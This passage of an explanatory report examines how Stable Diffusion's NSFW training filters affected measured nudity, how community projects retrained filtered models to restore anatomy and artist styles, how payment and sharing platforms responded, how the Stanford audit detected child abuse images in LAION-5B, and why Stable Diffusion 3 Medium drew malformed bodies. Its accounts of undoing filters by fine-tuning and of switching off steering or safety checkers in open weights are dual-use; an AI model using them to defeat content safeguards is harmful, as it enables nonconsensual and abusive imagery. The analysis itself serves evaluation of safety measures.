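They also tested MultiFusion, which combines version 1.4's image generator with a more capable text encoder. It scored 0.22, the same as version 2.1, although Stability AI had trained version 1.4 without the filter. A new text encoder can apparently lower the score as much as the change from version 1.4 to 2.1 did. Version 2 also had a new text encoder, so the filter may have caused only part of the six-point drop.

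### How much nudity did NudeNet find?

Counts from NudeNet alone avoid the problem with Q16. Most come from papers on concept erasure (changing a finished model so that it no longer produces certain content), which use version 2 for comparison. Besides the two already mentioned, these papers include *Semantic Surgery* (2025) and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

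| Study | I2P prompts | Version 1.4 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | all | 796 | 417 (2.0) | −48% |
| Heng and Soh | all | 809 | 555 (2.1) | −31% |
| *Semantic Surgery* | all | 751 | 515 (2.1) | −31% |
| Chen and colleagues | nudity level above 70 | 376 | 197 (2.1) | −48% |

Gandikota and colleagues describe their figures as numbers of images, but they may have counted exposed body parts, several of which can appear in one image. Heng and Soh counted body parts and got almost the same totals for both version 1.4 and the model that Gandikota and colleagues edited.

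The totals include a lot of skin that few people would call sexual. Heng and Soh and Chen and colleagues published full counts by body part:

| Exposed part | 1.4, Heng and Soh | 2.1, Heng and Soh | 1.4, Chen and colleagues | 2.1, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 295 | 154 | 116 | 29 |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Male genitalia | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Buttocks | 40 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
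| Male breasts | 21 | 12 | 25 | 18 |
| Armpits | 214 | 191 | 99 | 45 |
| Belly | 171 | 124 | 78 | 39 |
| Feet | 39 | 30 | 31 | 46 |

(Chen and colleagues give 376 as the total for version 1.4, but their counts add up to 385.)

In Heng and Soh's results, armpits, bellies and feet make up 52% of the detections for version 1.4 and 62% for version 2.1. Without them, detections fell from 385 in version 1.4 to 210 in version 2.1, a drop of 45% instead of the 31% for all detections. Detections of female breasts fell by 48% and those of armpits by only 11%, which is roughly what a filter for sexual images should do. Even the loosened filter of version 2.1 therefore seems to have worked better than the totals suggest.

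Chen and colleagues found a larger drop in female breasts, 75%, but they kept only the I2P prompts with a high level of nudity. I2P's scores record how often Stable Diffusion had produced inappropriate pictures from each prompt, so a different model would probably have produced less nudity than version 1 on these prompts even without a filter.

NudeNet is also unreliable. Heng and Soh checked 16 pictures from their own edited model that NudeNet had flagged as showing female genitalia, and only 10 did. NudeNet also often mistook male breasts for female ones. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a confidence threshold of 0.8 instead of Heng and Soh's 0.6 to reduce such errors.

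Counts from different studies are rarely comparable. For version 1.4, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 detections at a threshold of 0.75, leaving out armpits, bellies and feet. Heng and Soh counted 385 with the same exclusions and a looser threshold. The threshold can't be the only difference, because the 2026 paper found 49 cases of exposed male genitalia with its stricter test, while Heng and Soh found only 6.

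### Which filter did these studies test?

Three of the four studies in the first NudeNet table tested version 2.1, for which Stability AI had made the filter much weaker by raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.98. Chen and colleagues conclude from version 2.1 that filtering training data is not enough to remove nudity. But the last part of that model's training used the weaker filter, so their result can't show what a strict filter achieves.

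The results for version 2.0 are better evidence, and they show that its stricter filter didn't remove nudity completely either. Gandikota and colleagues still got 417 detections, and Schramowski and colleagues found exposed genitalia in 12% of the pictures for the nationality prompts. NudeNet was especially error-prone with male genitalia, so Gandikota and colleagues checked those detections by hand and found that version 2.0 had reduced them by 60%. The stricter filter may have removed more nudity than the later one.

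It is harder to tell how much nudity returned in version 2.1. Gandikota and colleagues' totals are unusually comparable with Heng and Soh's, since the two papers differ by less than 2% on version 1.4 and by a single detection on the same edited model. Comparing their totals, version 2.1 produced a third more detections than version 2.0. But the looser filter also let harmless pictures of people back into the training data, which would add armpits and bellies to the count. Gandikota and colleagues charted version 2.0's results by body part without listing the numbers, so the increase can't easily be divided into sexual and harmless detections.

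Brack and colleagues found no increase from version 2.0 (0.23) to version 2.1 (0.22). Their test would have missed most of a moderate increase, because it counted bare breasts only when Q16 flagged them.

### Where did the remaining nudity come from?

Some sexual images must have got past the classifier. Since a few hundred labelled pictures are often enough for Stable Diffusion to imitate a painter, a few thousand might be enough to teach it something about naked bodies. Nobody has published how many sexual images remained in Stability AI's filtered training data.

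Other images may have stayed in the training data because they showed only partial nudity. Pictures of swimwear, underwear or sculpture can score below a threshold meant for pornography. Such a picture had to score below 0.1 to be used for version 2.0, but almost any score was allowed in the last stage of version 2.1's training.

The U-Net could also have produced nudity by combining what it learned from permitted pictures, such as portraits, beach photographs and statues. This should work fairly well for a bare torso but much less well for genitalia, which few permitted photographs show.

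One of Heng and Soh's tests suggests that version 2.1 had learned from explicit images. When they asked directly for nudity in 1,000 pictures, NudeNet detected female genitalia 453 times with version 1.4 and 201 times with version 2.1. If the error rate was the same as in their check of 16 pictures, about 126 of the 201 detections were correct. That seems too many for a model that had to guess from clothed people and statues. They didn't run this test on version 2.0, which may have relied more on guessing.

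None of these papers tried to separate the explanations. That requires training models with every flagged image removed, as researchers did in later experiments.

### Did steering or editing work better?

The papers compared filtering with two ways of changing what an unfiltered model produces. Steering guides each picture away from a written description of unwanted content and leaves the weights alone. Editing trains the finished model a little further so that it avoids the content by itself. Lower numbers are better in this table:

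| Approach | Score on I2P's sexual prompts | Detections, Heng and Soh | Detections, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, unchanged | 0.35 | 809 | 376 |
| Filtered version 2 | 0.29 (2.0) | 555 (2.1) | 197 (2.1) |
| Version 1.4 with Schramowski and colleagues' steering | 0.06 (strongest setting) | 204 (medium setting) | 235 |
| Version 1.4 with Gandikota and colleagues' editing | 0.16 | 133 | 58 |
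| Version 1.4 with the study's own editing | – | 292 | 22 |

Steering and editing did better than filtering in most of these results, but the researchers were usually promoting a method of their own. In Chen and colleagues' test, however, steering and two editing methods did worse than version 2.1. The editing methods left 334 and 221 detections, compared with 197 for version 2.1.

Editing can also damage unrelated abilities. At its weakest setting, Gandikota and colleagues' method removed 83% of nudity, but a classifier became 7% less accurate at recognizing ordinary objects in the edited model's pictures. At a much stronger setting, it removed 92% of nudity and accuracy fell by 34%. But the editing took only 1,000 training steps with one picture each, compared with 1.4 million steps of 2,048 pictures for version 2.0's base model. This helps most when a developer already has a trained model,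 since building a new one requires the long training anyway.

Filtering and steering together gave the lowest score on the sexual prompts. With the strongest steering, version 2.0 scored 0.05 and version 1.4 scored 0.06. This difference means little, because most of the pictures still flagged at that level may be false positives.

Brack and colleagues nevertheless argue that steering is more promising than filtering alone, partly because a model that has seen inappropriate material is better at recognizing what to avoid. Their results don't support this reason, since the filtered models responded to steering at least as well as the unfiltered ones. With the better steering method, versions 1.4 and 1.5 scored 0.05 on the sexual prompts, version 2.0 scored 0.04 and version 2.1 scored 0.03. They argue more convincingly that people disagree about what is inappropriate, and that changing a written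 description is much easier than training a new model.

But if a model's weights are open, users can leave steering off, just as they can with the safety checker. Filtering and editing change the weights that people download. Gandikota and colleagues claim that users can't get around their edit even with access to the weights, but the counts here measure only what the models produce as released, before anyone trains them further.

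## How were the missing abilities restored, and at what cost?

Mostaque told critics of the filter that they could fine-tune version 2 on sexual content themselves, and gave the same advice to people who missed celebrities and artists. "So if you want them, you'd need to fine-tune back in," he wrote, according to The Decoder. He suggested DreamBooth, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model one person, object or style from a handful of pictures. That can work for a missing style, but the projects to restore anatomy used or planned to use millions of pictures.

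Some users could get nudity without any further training. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, a user who had tested version 2 called producing NSFW content "trivial", though another person assumed the model was safe for work unless somebody fine-tuned it. The tester ran a Twitter bot that made pictures with Stable Diffusion, and used version 1.5's safety checker because the software didn't include one for version 2.0 by default.

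### Unstable Diffusion's campaign

Unstable Diffusion, the community devoted to unrestricted models, started a crowdfunding campaign on Kickstarter in December 2022. It promised a model that could "better handle human anatomy" and raised $56,177 from 867 backers, according to CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI-Generated Art*.

The group said that $25,000 would pay for training on 75 million pictures. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* reports that about a third would be anime and cosplay, a third photographs, and a third artworks from the portfolio sites ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance. The plan could therefore have brought back art styles as well as anatomy.

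The Decoder reported that the group wanted to break away from the basic Stable Diffusion model, but $25,000 was far too little to train a comparable model from scratch. Version 1 took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors and cost $600,000, or $4 an hour. At that rate, $25,000 would buy 6,250 hours, about 4% as many. The group must have planned to start from weights someone else had already trained, or to accept a much weaker model.

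Kickstarter suspended the campaign and refunded the backers, according to Kotaku. It also changed its policy on AI art, Game World Observer reported. Although the campaign was notorious for pornography, Kickstarter's public explanation was mostly about protecting artists. Its chief executive, Everette Taylor, said the company would always be on the side of "creative work and the humans behind that work". Kickstarter would consider, among other things, whether a project copied or mimicked an artist's work, according to 80 Level's *Kickstarter Changes Guidelines for AI Projects on the Platform*.

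Unstable Diffusion blamed "a loud subset of artists" and asked supporters to pay through its own website. The software company PromptLayer's blog post *Unstable Diffusion*, a weak source, puts these donations at about $26,000 by mid-2023. If that is right, the group still collected the $25,000 it had said it needed. There seems to be no public record of a finished model trained on the 75 million pictures.

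### Waifu Diffusion, Pony Diffusion and Chroma

Waifu Diffusion, an anime project, published an unusually complete account of its costs. For version 1.3, released in October 2022, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 680,000 tagged pictures from an anime image board, going through the set ten times. Training took about ten days on eight A40 processors and cost roughly $3,100, according to harubaru's *Waifu Diffusion 1.3 Release Notes*. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no known filter to undo, so these figures are for teaching a model a new speciality.

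The next version did start from a filtered model. In *Waifu Diffusion 1.4 Overview*, harubaru originally planned to continue from Waifu Diffusion 1.3, using 10 to 20 million pictures and eight A100s. But by January 2023, according to a comment under the plan, the team had released a model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 2.1 base. The plan gives no reason for the switch, but the team evidently didn't consider the filter a decisive reason to stay with version 1. The team also had less to restore than if it had started from 2.0, because Stability AI had already loosened the filter for 2.1.

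A beta of Waifu Diffusion 1.5 followed, built on the 768-pixel model of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained on photographs as well as anime. CafeAI's *Japanese Release Notes* call it preliminary and warn that a model with such a wide range needs "a substantial investment of time and computational resources". The team doesn't seem to have published the cost of either model built on version 2.1.

Pony Diffusion V6 XL, from early 2024, is a retrained version of Stable Diffusion XL that specializes in cartoon ponies, anime and furry art (animals with human traits). In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, its maker, AstraliteHeart, described selecting 2.6 million pictures from about 10 million. AstraliteHeart's company, PurpleSmartAI, states that the set had equal shares of safe, questionable and explicit pictures, so almost 900,000 would be explicit.

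PurpleSmartAI also filtered out explicit pictures of underage characters, but a model can still combine concepts it learned separately, which is what Mostaque worried about.

Subscribers to the group's server helped pay for the project, according to the credits in a copy of its model card, *Pony Diffusion V6 XL*. The computing time doesn't seem to be public, but two similar projects give an idea of the scale. Cagliostro Research Lab made the anime model *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025) by training Stable Diffusion XL on 8.4 million pictures for about 2,650 processor hours. The maker of bigASP, another retrained XL, reports in *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting 16k* that each of its first two versions took a little less than a week on eight H100 processors, or under 1,344 processor hours. Judging by the title, a later experiment cost about 16,000, presumably dollars.

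Chroma was a much larger project. Its maker, who goes by lodestones, started from FLUX.1-schnell, an open model by Black Forest Labs, which former Stability AI researchers founded. In *Chroma*, lodestones promised a "fully uncensored" model and wanted to reintroduce "missing anatomical concepts". Black Forest Labs hasn't published the training data, so it isn't certain that a filter had removed those concepts.

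lodestones selected 5 million pictures from 20 million and had used more than 6,000 H100 hours by the time of that description. The finished models had taken about 105,000, according to the release announcement in Diffus' *Chroma* (2025). An anonymous donor paid for the training run and the data collection, as lodestones acknowledged in *Chroma1-Base*.

### How did the cost compare with the original training?

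The last column compares each project's processor hours with the 150,000 that version 1 took. For Unstable Diffusion, it compares the planned budget with version 1's $600,000. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Project | Starting model | Pictures | Processor hours | Money | Share of version 1's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waifu Diffusion 1.3 (2022) | 1.4 | 680,000 | 1,920 (A40) | $3,100 | 1.3% |
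| Unstable Diffusion's plan (2022) | – | 75 million | – | $25,000 | 4% |
| Waifu Diffusion 1.4 (by January 2023) | 2.1 base | 10 to 20 million planned | – | – | – |
| Pony Diffusion V6 XL (2024) | XL | 2.6 million | – | – | – |
| Animagine XL 4.0 (2025) | XL | 8.4 million | 2,650 (H100) | – | 1.8% |
| Chroma (2025) | FLUX.1-schnell | 5 million | 105,000 (H100) | – | 70% |

Waifu Diffusion 1.3 started from a version 1 model, so the two can be compared directly. Training Waifu Diffusion took 1.3% as many hours but cost only 0.5% as much, because the team paid about $1.60 an hour for its slower processors.

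The ratios for XL and FLUX.1 are less meaningful because the developers of those models haven't published their training hours, and an H100 does at least twice as much work per hour as an A100. If each H100 hour counts as at least two A100 hours, Chroma used more computing power than all of version 1's training. But Chroma has 8.9 billion parameters, about ten times as many as version 1's U-Net, so each training picture takes much more computation to process.

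Stable Diffusion 3 is a better comparison for Chroma because it is from the same generation. It cost around $10 million to train. If lodestones' donor paid $2 to $3 per H100 hour, Chroma cost between $210,000 and $315,000, or 2% to 3% as much. FLUX.1 may have cost more or less to train than Stable Diffusion 3, but Chroma's cost was probably closer to 3% of FLUX.1's than to 70%.

These projects did much more than restore anatomy. Waifu Diffusion and Animagine taught their models to draw thousands of cartoon characters, and lodestones cut FLUX.1 from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion and changed how it processes prompts. Replacing the oversized part took only a day on one consumer graphics card, so it explains little of that project's total. Restoring anatomy alone must have cost less than these totals, but none of the projects measured how much.

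Stability AI's own attempt to undo some of the filter's effects took much more training than outsiders' attempts did. The extra training for 2.1 base was about 16% of the original amount. The company returned to a broad collection in which most pictures had already passed the strict filter, so much of that training repeated what the model had already learned. Outsiders could choose pictures that nearly all showed what they wanted the model to learn.

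Removing something from a trained model can take less computing time than adding something, although Mostaque had argued that adding is much easier. Gandikota and colleagues' edit removed most detected nudity with only 1,000 pictures, whereas Waifu Diffusion 1.3 was trained on 6.8 million, counting repeats. Mostaque's argument is stronger if removal must be complete and leave everything else intact, which the edit did not achieve.

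### How did Greg Rutkowski's style come back?

In 2023, a Civitai user called Lykon published a LoRA, a small file, to restore Rutkowski's style, saying that the artist's name had been one of the most used in version 1.5 prompts and was now "mostly gone". Lykon called the result imperfect but "close enough", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed*. The change of text encoder is a more likely cause of the loss of artists' styles in version 2 than the one Dupré gives, which is that Stability AI was responding to complaints like Rutkowski's.

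Lykon offered to take the file down if Rutkowski asked, but also argued that "an accurate immortal depiction of his style" was in everyone's interest. Rutkowski had already said publicly that he didn't want his art in AI systems, so he presumably disagreed. He doesn't seem to have replied to Lykon in public. Harrison Dupré quotes comments about AI in general that Rutkowski had recently made to the BBC. He said that the work artists had done over many years "has been taken from us so easily" and that his own future was "under a huge question mark".

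Even if Lykon had removed the file at Rutkowski's request, someone else could have uploaded a copy or made a new version from a folder of Rutkowski's paintings. An artist who objects has to find and contest each add-on separately.

A file like Lykon's can be small because the base model can already paint dragons, armour and stormy skies. The LoRA mainly has to shift the colours, brushwork and composition towards Rutkowski's. A body part that is largely missing from the training pictures is harder to add, because the model has to learn how it looks from different angles, in different poses and light, and how it joins the rest of the body. A small add-on might produce a few standard poses, but correct anatomy in any picture users request probably takes many more examples.

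The difference is only one of degree, since people have also made small add-ons for nudity, and researchers have tested how quickly fine-tuning undoes a filter. The difference also depends on how much the filter left in the training data. Version 2.1 was trained on some explicit pictures, so a LoRA for that model could strengthen an ability it already had.

### Did Pony Diffusion's maker hide artists' names?

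Stability AI probably didn't delete artists' names from its captions, despite The Algorithmic Bridge's claim that it had. PurpleSmartAI, the maker of Pony Diffusion, openly states that it removed them from its training captions. AstraliteHeart said this was a matter of principle, because the model should "foster creativity" and not replicate other people's styles. The company also ran an opt-out programme for source material.

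Some users have reported that AstraliteHeart replaced each artist's name with a meaningless code instead of removing it. If so, the model would have learned to associate each code with an artist's style, and anyone who guessed a code could use it to imitate that style. Neither PurpleSmartAI's description nor AstraliteHeart's post confirms this. The post describes the missing names as a handicap, which fits deletion better, but AstraliteHeart would have had little reason to mention the codes if they were meant to be secret.

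Either way, an outside group withheld artist styles from its own users, in a model that appealed to them partly because of the sexual content the group had added. AstraliteHeart admitted that this put the model at a "considerable disadvantage", because artists' names improve quality and help users keep a consistent look. Users responded as they had to version 2, and one person's collection of style LoRAs for Pony Diffusion became, in AstraliteHeart's words, "exceptionally popular".

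For the next version, AstraliteHeart planned "super artists", which were groups of pictures in a similar style. Software would first learn to group the pictures, using the artists' identities as a guide, and people would then improve the groups by judging whether two pictures had a similar style. Each group would get a neutral label such as "sketch_42". Users could no longer request an artist by name, but the model would still learn from that artist's pictures, and a group dominated by one prolific artist might reproduce that artist's style quite closely.

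Deleting artists' names from captions also doesn't remove their signatures from the pictures. PurpleSmartAI warns that V6 sometimes adds fake signatures that are hard to remove, presumably because so many of its training pictures were signed.

### Did restored models match unfiltered ones?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A fair test would fine-tune a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same new pictures, then compare how well they draw anatomy and everything else. Waifu Diffusion comes closest, since version 1.3 started from an unfiltered model and 1.4 from a filtered one. But the team also changed the training pictures, and the newer base model had a different text encoder, so comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of filtering, just as comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 wouldn't.

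Pony Diffusion's success suggests that a restored model can satisfy people within its speciality. Its maker, AstraliteHeart, mentions the many models that others derived from V6, although some uses went beyond what AstraliteHeart had intended. Pony Diffusion may be popular as much for the characters it can draw and its ability to follow long descriptions as for its anatomy.

Chroma's base model had about 43,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, compared with 281,000 for Animagine XL 4.0. The gap is weak evidence of how well Chroma draws bodies, because Chroma is much larger and needs better hardware, and lodestones meant the base model mainly as a starting point for others.

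Many of the retrained models also lost range. Cagliostro Research Lab warns that Animagine may not respond well to ordinary sentences, because the lab trained it on lists of tags, and that it still draws hands and fingers poorly. AstraliteHeart found that the safe pictures in V6's training set weren't varied enough, even though safe and other non-explicit pictures made up most of the set. A user who wanted both version 2's landscapes and buildings and version 1's nudes might not have got them all from a model like this.

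Chroma was meant to be a general model, trained on photographs and paintings as well as anime. It is therefore the most relevant case for judging whether retraining can fully repair a filtered model, and it was also by far the most expensive. lodestones has published no measurements of how well Chroma renders anatomy compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

### Could sharing sites and payment companies stop these projects?

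PayPal also cut off a project's funding, as Kickstarter had. Cagliostro Research Lab collected donations for its anime models through Ko-fi, a site for tipping creators, and withdrew the money through PayPal. PayPal flagged the account and eventually banned it, and the lab had to refund all the donations. The lab turned to cryptocurrency and later added GitHub's sponsorship scheme. lodestones also accepts cryptocurrency, as well as Ko-fi donations, but the anonymous donor mattered far more to Chroma.

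Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly fee, removed three accounts that sold nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images of real people after a reporter asked about them, according to 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon*. One seller had told subscribers that making pictures was part of the seller's livelihood. Removing an account stops that income, but the seller keeps the model and can look for customers elsewhere.

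Sharing sites have more direct control because they can delete model files. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. The ban covered the add-ons most useful for deepfakes, but not general models that had relearned anatomy. Anyone can combine such a model with an add-on from another site or one they made themselves.

These limits probably affected who could afford a large retraining more than whether one happened. A single payment company can cut off a group that relies on many small payments, but not a project with one rich donor. The cheapest retrainings needed neither kind of funding, since a few people could have split the $3,100 cost of Waifu Diffusion 1.3.

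The work was still going on in August 2026, when Chroma's maker released version 0.3 of Kroma, a retrained version of the newer open image model Krea 2. The main file is about 51 gigabytes, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Kroma v0.3* (2026), and other people published compressed copies of the fast version within hours. One Hugging Face user had already tried an earlier Kroma as a LoRA on top of Krea 2 and called it "really good at anatomy" in a discussion titled *it did only anime then suddenly it did photo too*. The cost of retraining falls mostly on the first group to do it, because everyone else can then download the result as a LoRA and add it to their own copy of the model.

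## How did Stability AI filter its later models, and what happened to their quality?

After version 2.1, Stability AI stopped publishing its filter's threshold, so anyone who wants to explain a fault in a later model has to guess how many pictures of people the company removed from the training data.

| Model | Training data | Filter for sexual images | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.1 (2022) | aesthetic subset of LAION-5B | LAION's classifier | 0.1, then 0.98 |
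| XL (2023) | "internal dataset" | none mentioned in the paper | – |
| 3 Medium (June 2024) | 1 billion pictures, partly synthetic | unnamed NSFW-detection models | not given |
| 3.5 (October 2024) | synthetic and filtered public data | no details | not given |

### Stable Diffusion XL

Podell and colleagues described the image dimensions in XL's dataset in detail but did not discuss sexual content. Stability AI said slightly more in a statement printed in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). A spokesperson said that the company's models were trained on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that it had "subsequently fine-tuned these models to mitigate residual behaviors". Those models may include XL, but the spokesperson named only version 1.5, to point out that Runway had released it.

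XL easily beat the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion in Stability AI's user study, despite any filtering of its training data. Crowdworkers who judged how well pictures fit their prompts chose an early release of XL over Midjourney 5.1 in 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons. But XL was also much larger than the earlier versions, so its success doesn't show how any filtering affected image quality.

Podell and colleagues did measure how discarding pictures for being too small affected quality. They trained three models on ImageNet to make 512-pixel pictures. One model used only the 70,000 pictures with both sides at least that long, and scored an FID of 43.84. A model that used every picture scored 39.76. The best model, at 36.53, used every picture and also received each one's original size as an extra input, so that users could ask for the look of a large picture.

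That cut was probably far deeper than any made by an NSFW filter, so the numbers don't apply to NSFW filtering. The remedy doesn't apply either, because although a developer could keep sexual images and label them with their NSFW scores, anyone running an open model could then request a high score.

### What did the Stanford audit find?

Five months after XL's release, a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) gave developers a new reason to filter. Thiel (2023), then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of online technology, described the search in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. According to 404 Media, it found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

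American law forbids most researchers to view such images, even to check them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed none. Thiel described their method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team took links that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
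2. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at them. The staff rejected mistakes and noted cases where they couldn't judge a person's age.
3. Using the CLIP embeddings that came with the dataset, the team looked for pictures similar to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. To find abuse images that nobody had catalogued, the team ran a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety organization, and sent its top results to the Canadian centre.
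5. The team also compared exact file fingerprints, or hashes, in LAION's metadata with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, so the audit could have missed abuse images that were available to earlier developers. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times what he had found.

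Even then, the images would be a tiny share of 5.85 billion. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel accepted that they might not drastically change what a model can produce, since it can already combine the concepts of sex and children. But he thought they probably had some influence, and that repeated copies of one image could reinforce a particular victim's likeness.

Mostaque had defended the version 2 filter by pointing to the concepts a model could combine. The audit identified another problem, which is that anyone who downloads the pictures may possess illegal ones before training starts. It also showed that a crude filter for sexual images would have excluded most of the illegal pictures, since Thiel told Hendrix that the majority had scored above 0.9 on LAION's own classifier. CompVis had trained the first stage of version 1 without such a filter.

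Version 2 therefore looked better after the audit than when users were complaining about it. Thiel called version 1.5 "a toxic base-level model". In Fortune (2023), he urged legitimate sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, particularly where it had no safeguards and people often used it to make abusive images.

### What did the cleaned dataset leave out?

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 and published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had computed hashes of the original pictures in early 2023 (LAION, 2024). It compared these with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches and removed them without opening any links.

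LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to abuse images known to its partners. That claim is too strong, because an exact hash only matches an identical file, and resaving a picture changes the file. LAION found only 1,714 matches for the 3,114 hashes Thiel had supplied. Hash lists also can't include abuse images that nobody has reported, so the result doesn't refute Thiel's guess about the total.

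Removing only the matches would have created another danger. Anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION hid those links among tens of millions of others by applying further filters, and released two editions:

| Edition | Further links removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|
| research | score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in the text | 65 million (1.1%) |
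| research-safe | also everything with a score above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

LAION chose a threshold of 0.45 after looking at samples from the original dataset, and judged that it removed most sexual images. Version 2.0's threshold was much stricter. Version 2.1's was looser. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the known abuse images scored above 0.99, so version 2.1's threshold would still have caught most of them, but it would have missed some. Thiel had sent LAION separate hashes for 92 samples with scores below 0.95.

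Thiel doubted that deleting individual links was enough. He told Hendrix that datasets needed a more drastic change, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children, the choice Mostaque had described in 2022.

### How did Stability AI filter version 3?

The paper on version 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), appeared three months after the audit. Its researchers filtered out explicit content with "NSFW-detection models" before the main training, and also removed near-duplicates and pictures with low predicted aesthetic scores. They justified the filtering as an effective way to limit what a model can do, but didn't name the detectors, give a threshold or say how many pictures they removed. Their description of the filtering doesn't mention checking pictures against lists of known abuse images.

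Stability AI gives some training figures in its model card for *stable-diffusion-3-medium*, the smaller version that it released to the public. The company trained the model on 1 billion pictures, then fine-tuned it on 30 million that it considered attractive and 3 million from data on people's preferences. Testers inside and outside the company tried to make the model produce explicit images, nonconsensual nudity and child abuse material, but the card doesn't include their results.

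### What went wrong with people lying on grass?

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company claimed success with "realism in hands and faces", where other models often failed. Within a day or so, users were posting the model's pictures of people with mangled limbs and bodies.

Ars Technica's *Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI generated body horror* (2024) describes two of the Reddit threads. One, called "Is this release supposed to be a joke?", was mostly about limbs, hands and feet. The other asked why the model was so bad at "girls lying on the grass", where whole bodies came out wrong. Xataka On's *The ‘Compact’ Version of Stable Diffusion 3 Is Here* mentions similar failures with women in water. The prompts were simple and not sexual.

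The company had credited the promised improvement in hands and faces to innovations such as a new autoencoder, which stores 16 numbers for each location in the latent instead of 4. The version 3 researchers had found that this improved the FID of reconstructed pictures from 2.41 to 1.06. But an autoencoder only preserves detail, so a better one can't correct the mistake if the main network puts an arm where a leg should be.

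### Was the filter to blame?

PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that many users blamed the model's poor anatomy on the censoring of NSFW content. In a forum thread started by a user called j4k3, someone summarized the theory that this censoring had "crippled" the model's understanding of poses and anatomy.

The theory is plausible because an NSFW detector is more likely to flag a picture of a woman lying down than one of the same woman standing at a bus stop. Pictures of people lying down are also already less common. Suppose a dataset has 95 million pictures of upright people and 5 million of people lying down, and the filter removes 5% of the first group and 60% of the second. The dataset loses less than 8% of its pictures of people, but the model has only 2 million left to learn what people look like lying down.

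The filter is documented, and the failures occurred where it would do the most damage. It explains the problems with hands less convincingly, because ordinary photographs of people cooking, typing or waving show hands clearly, and a detector would flag few of them as explicit. Users also had no version of Medium trained without the filter, so they couldn't test their theory that it caused the failures.

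Comparing prompts could have partly tested whether the filter was responsible. If it was, images of women lying on grass should have come out worse than equally unusual poses that look nothing like pornography, such as a mechanic lying under a car or a gymnast upside down. If all of these came out equally badly, the model probably had trouble with any body that wasn't upright. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

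### Was the model too small or unfinished?

According to Stability AI's FAQ page *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Medium had 2 billion parameters and Large, which customers could use only through online services, had 8 billion. Size made some difference on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. In the version 3 researchers' tests at 512 pixels, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.68.

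However, Stable Diffusion XL scored only 0.55, version 2.1 scored 0.50 and version 1.5 scored 0.43. Version 1.5's U-Net has fewer than half as many parameters as Medium, yet it wasn't notorious for this fault, so Medium's small size may have made the problem worse but can't explain it alone. Like FID, GenEval can miss this fault, because it doesn't penalize a woman with three arms if she is the only person in the picture.

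j4k3 argued that the faults were typical of a base model, and expected Stability AI to have a better, fine-tuned version on its own website. The model card counts against the first part of this, since the company had already fine-tuned Medium on 33 million pictures. That doesn't mean the work was finished. Stability AI promised at the launch to keep improving the model, as companies usually do, and later conceded that it hadn't been good enough.

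### Did training go wrong, or did the company alter the weights?

There is some indirect evidence of a training problem. As *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* explains, training could become unstable when the researchers moved from small pictures to large ones. In the attention formula, the products of Q and K grew without limit, and softmax then gave almost all the weight to very few locations. The researchers prevented this by rescaling every vector in Q and K before multiplying them:

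$$\hat q_i=g_i\,\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}q_j^{2}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector and $g_i$ is a scale that the network learns. They illustrated the instability with a 2-billion-parameter model, the same size as Medium. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium* later listed this rescaling among that model's features, so the first Medium may have lacked it.

A network that attends to too few locations could well fit the parts of a body together wrongly. But it should also have trouble with bicycles and horses, and users complained mostly about people. Stability AI hasn't said that Medium's training went wrong.

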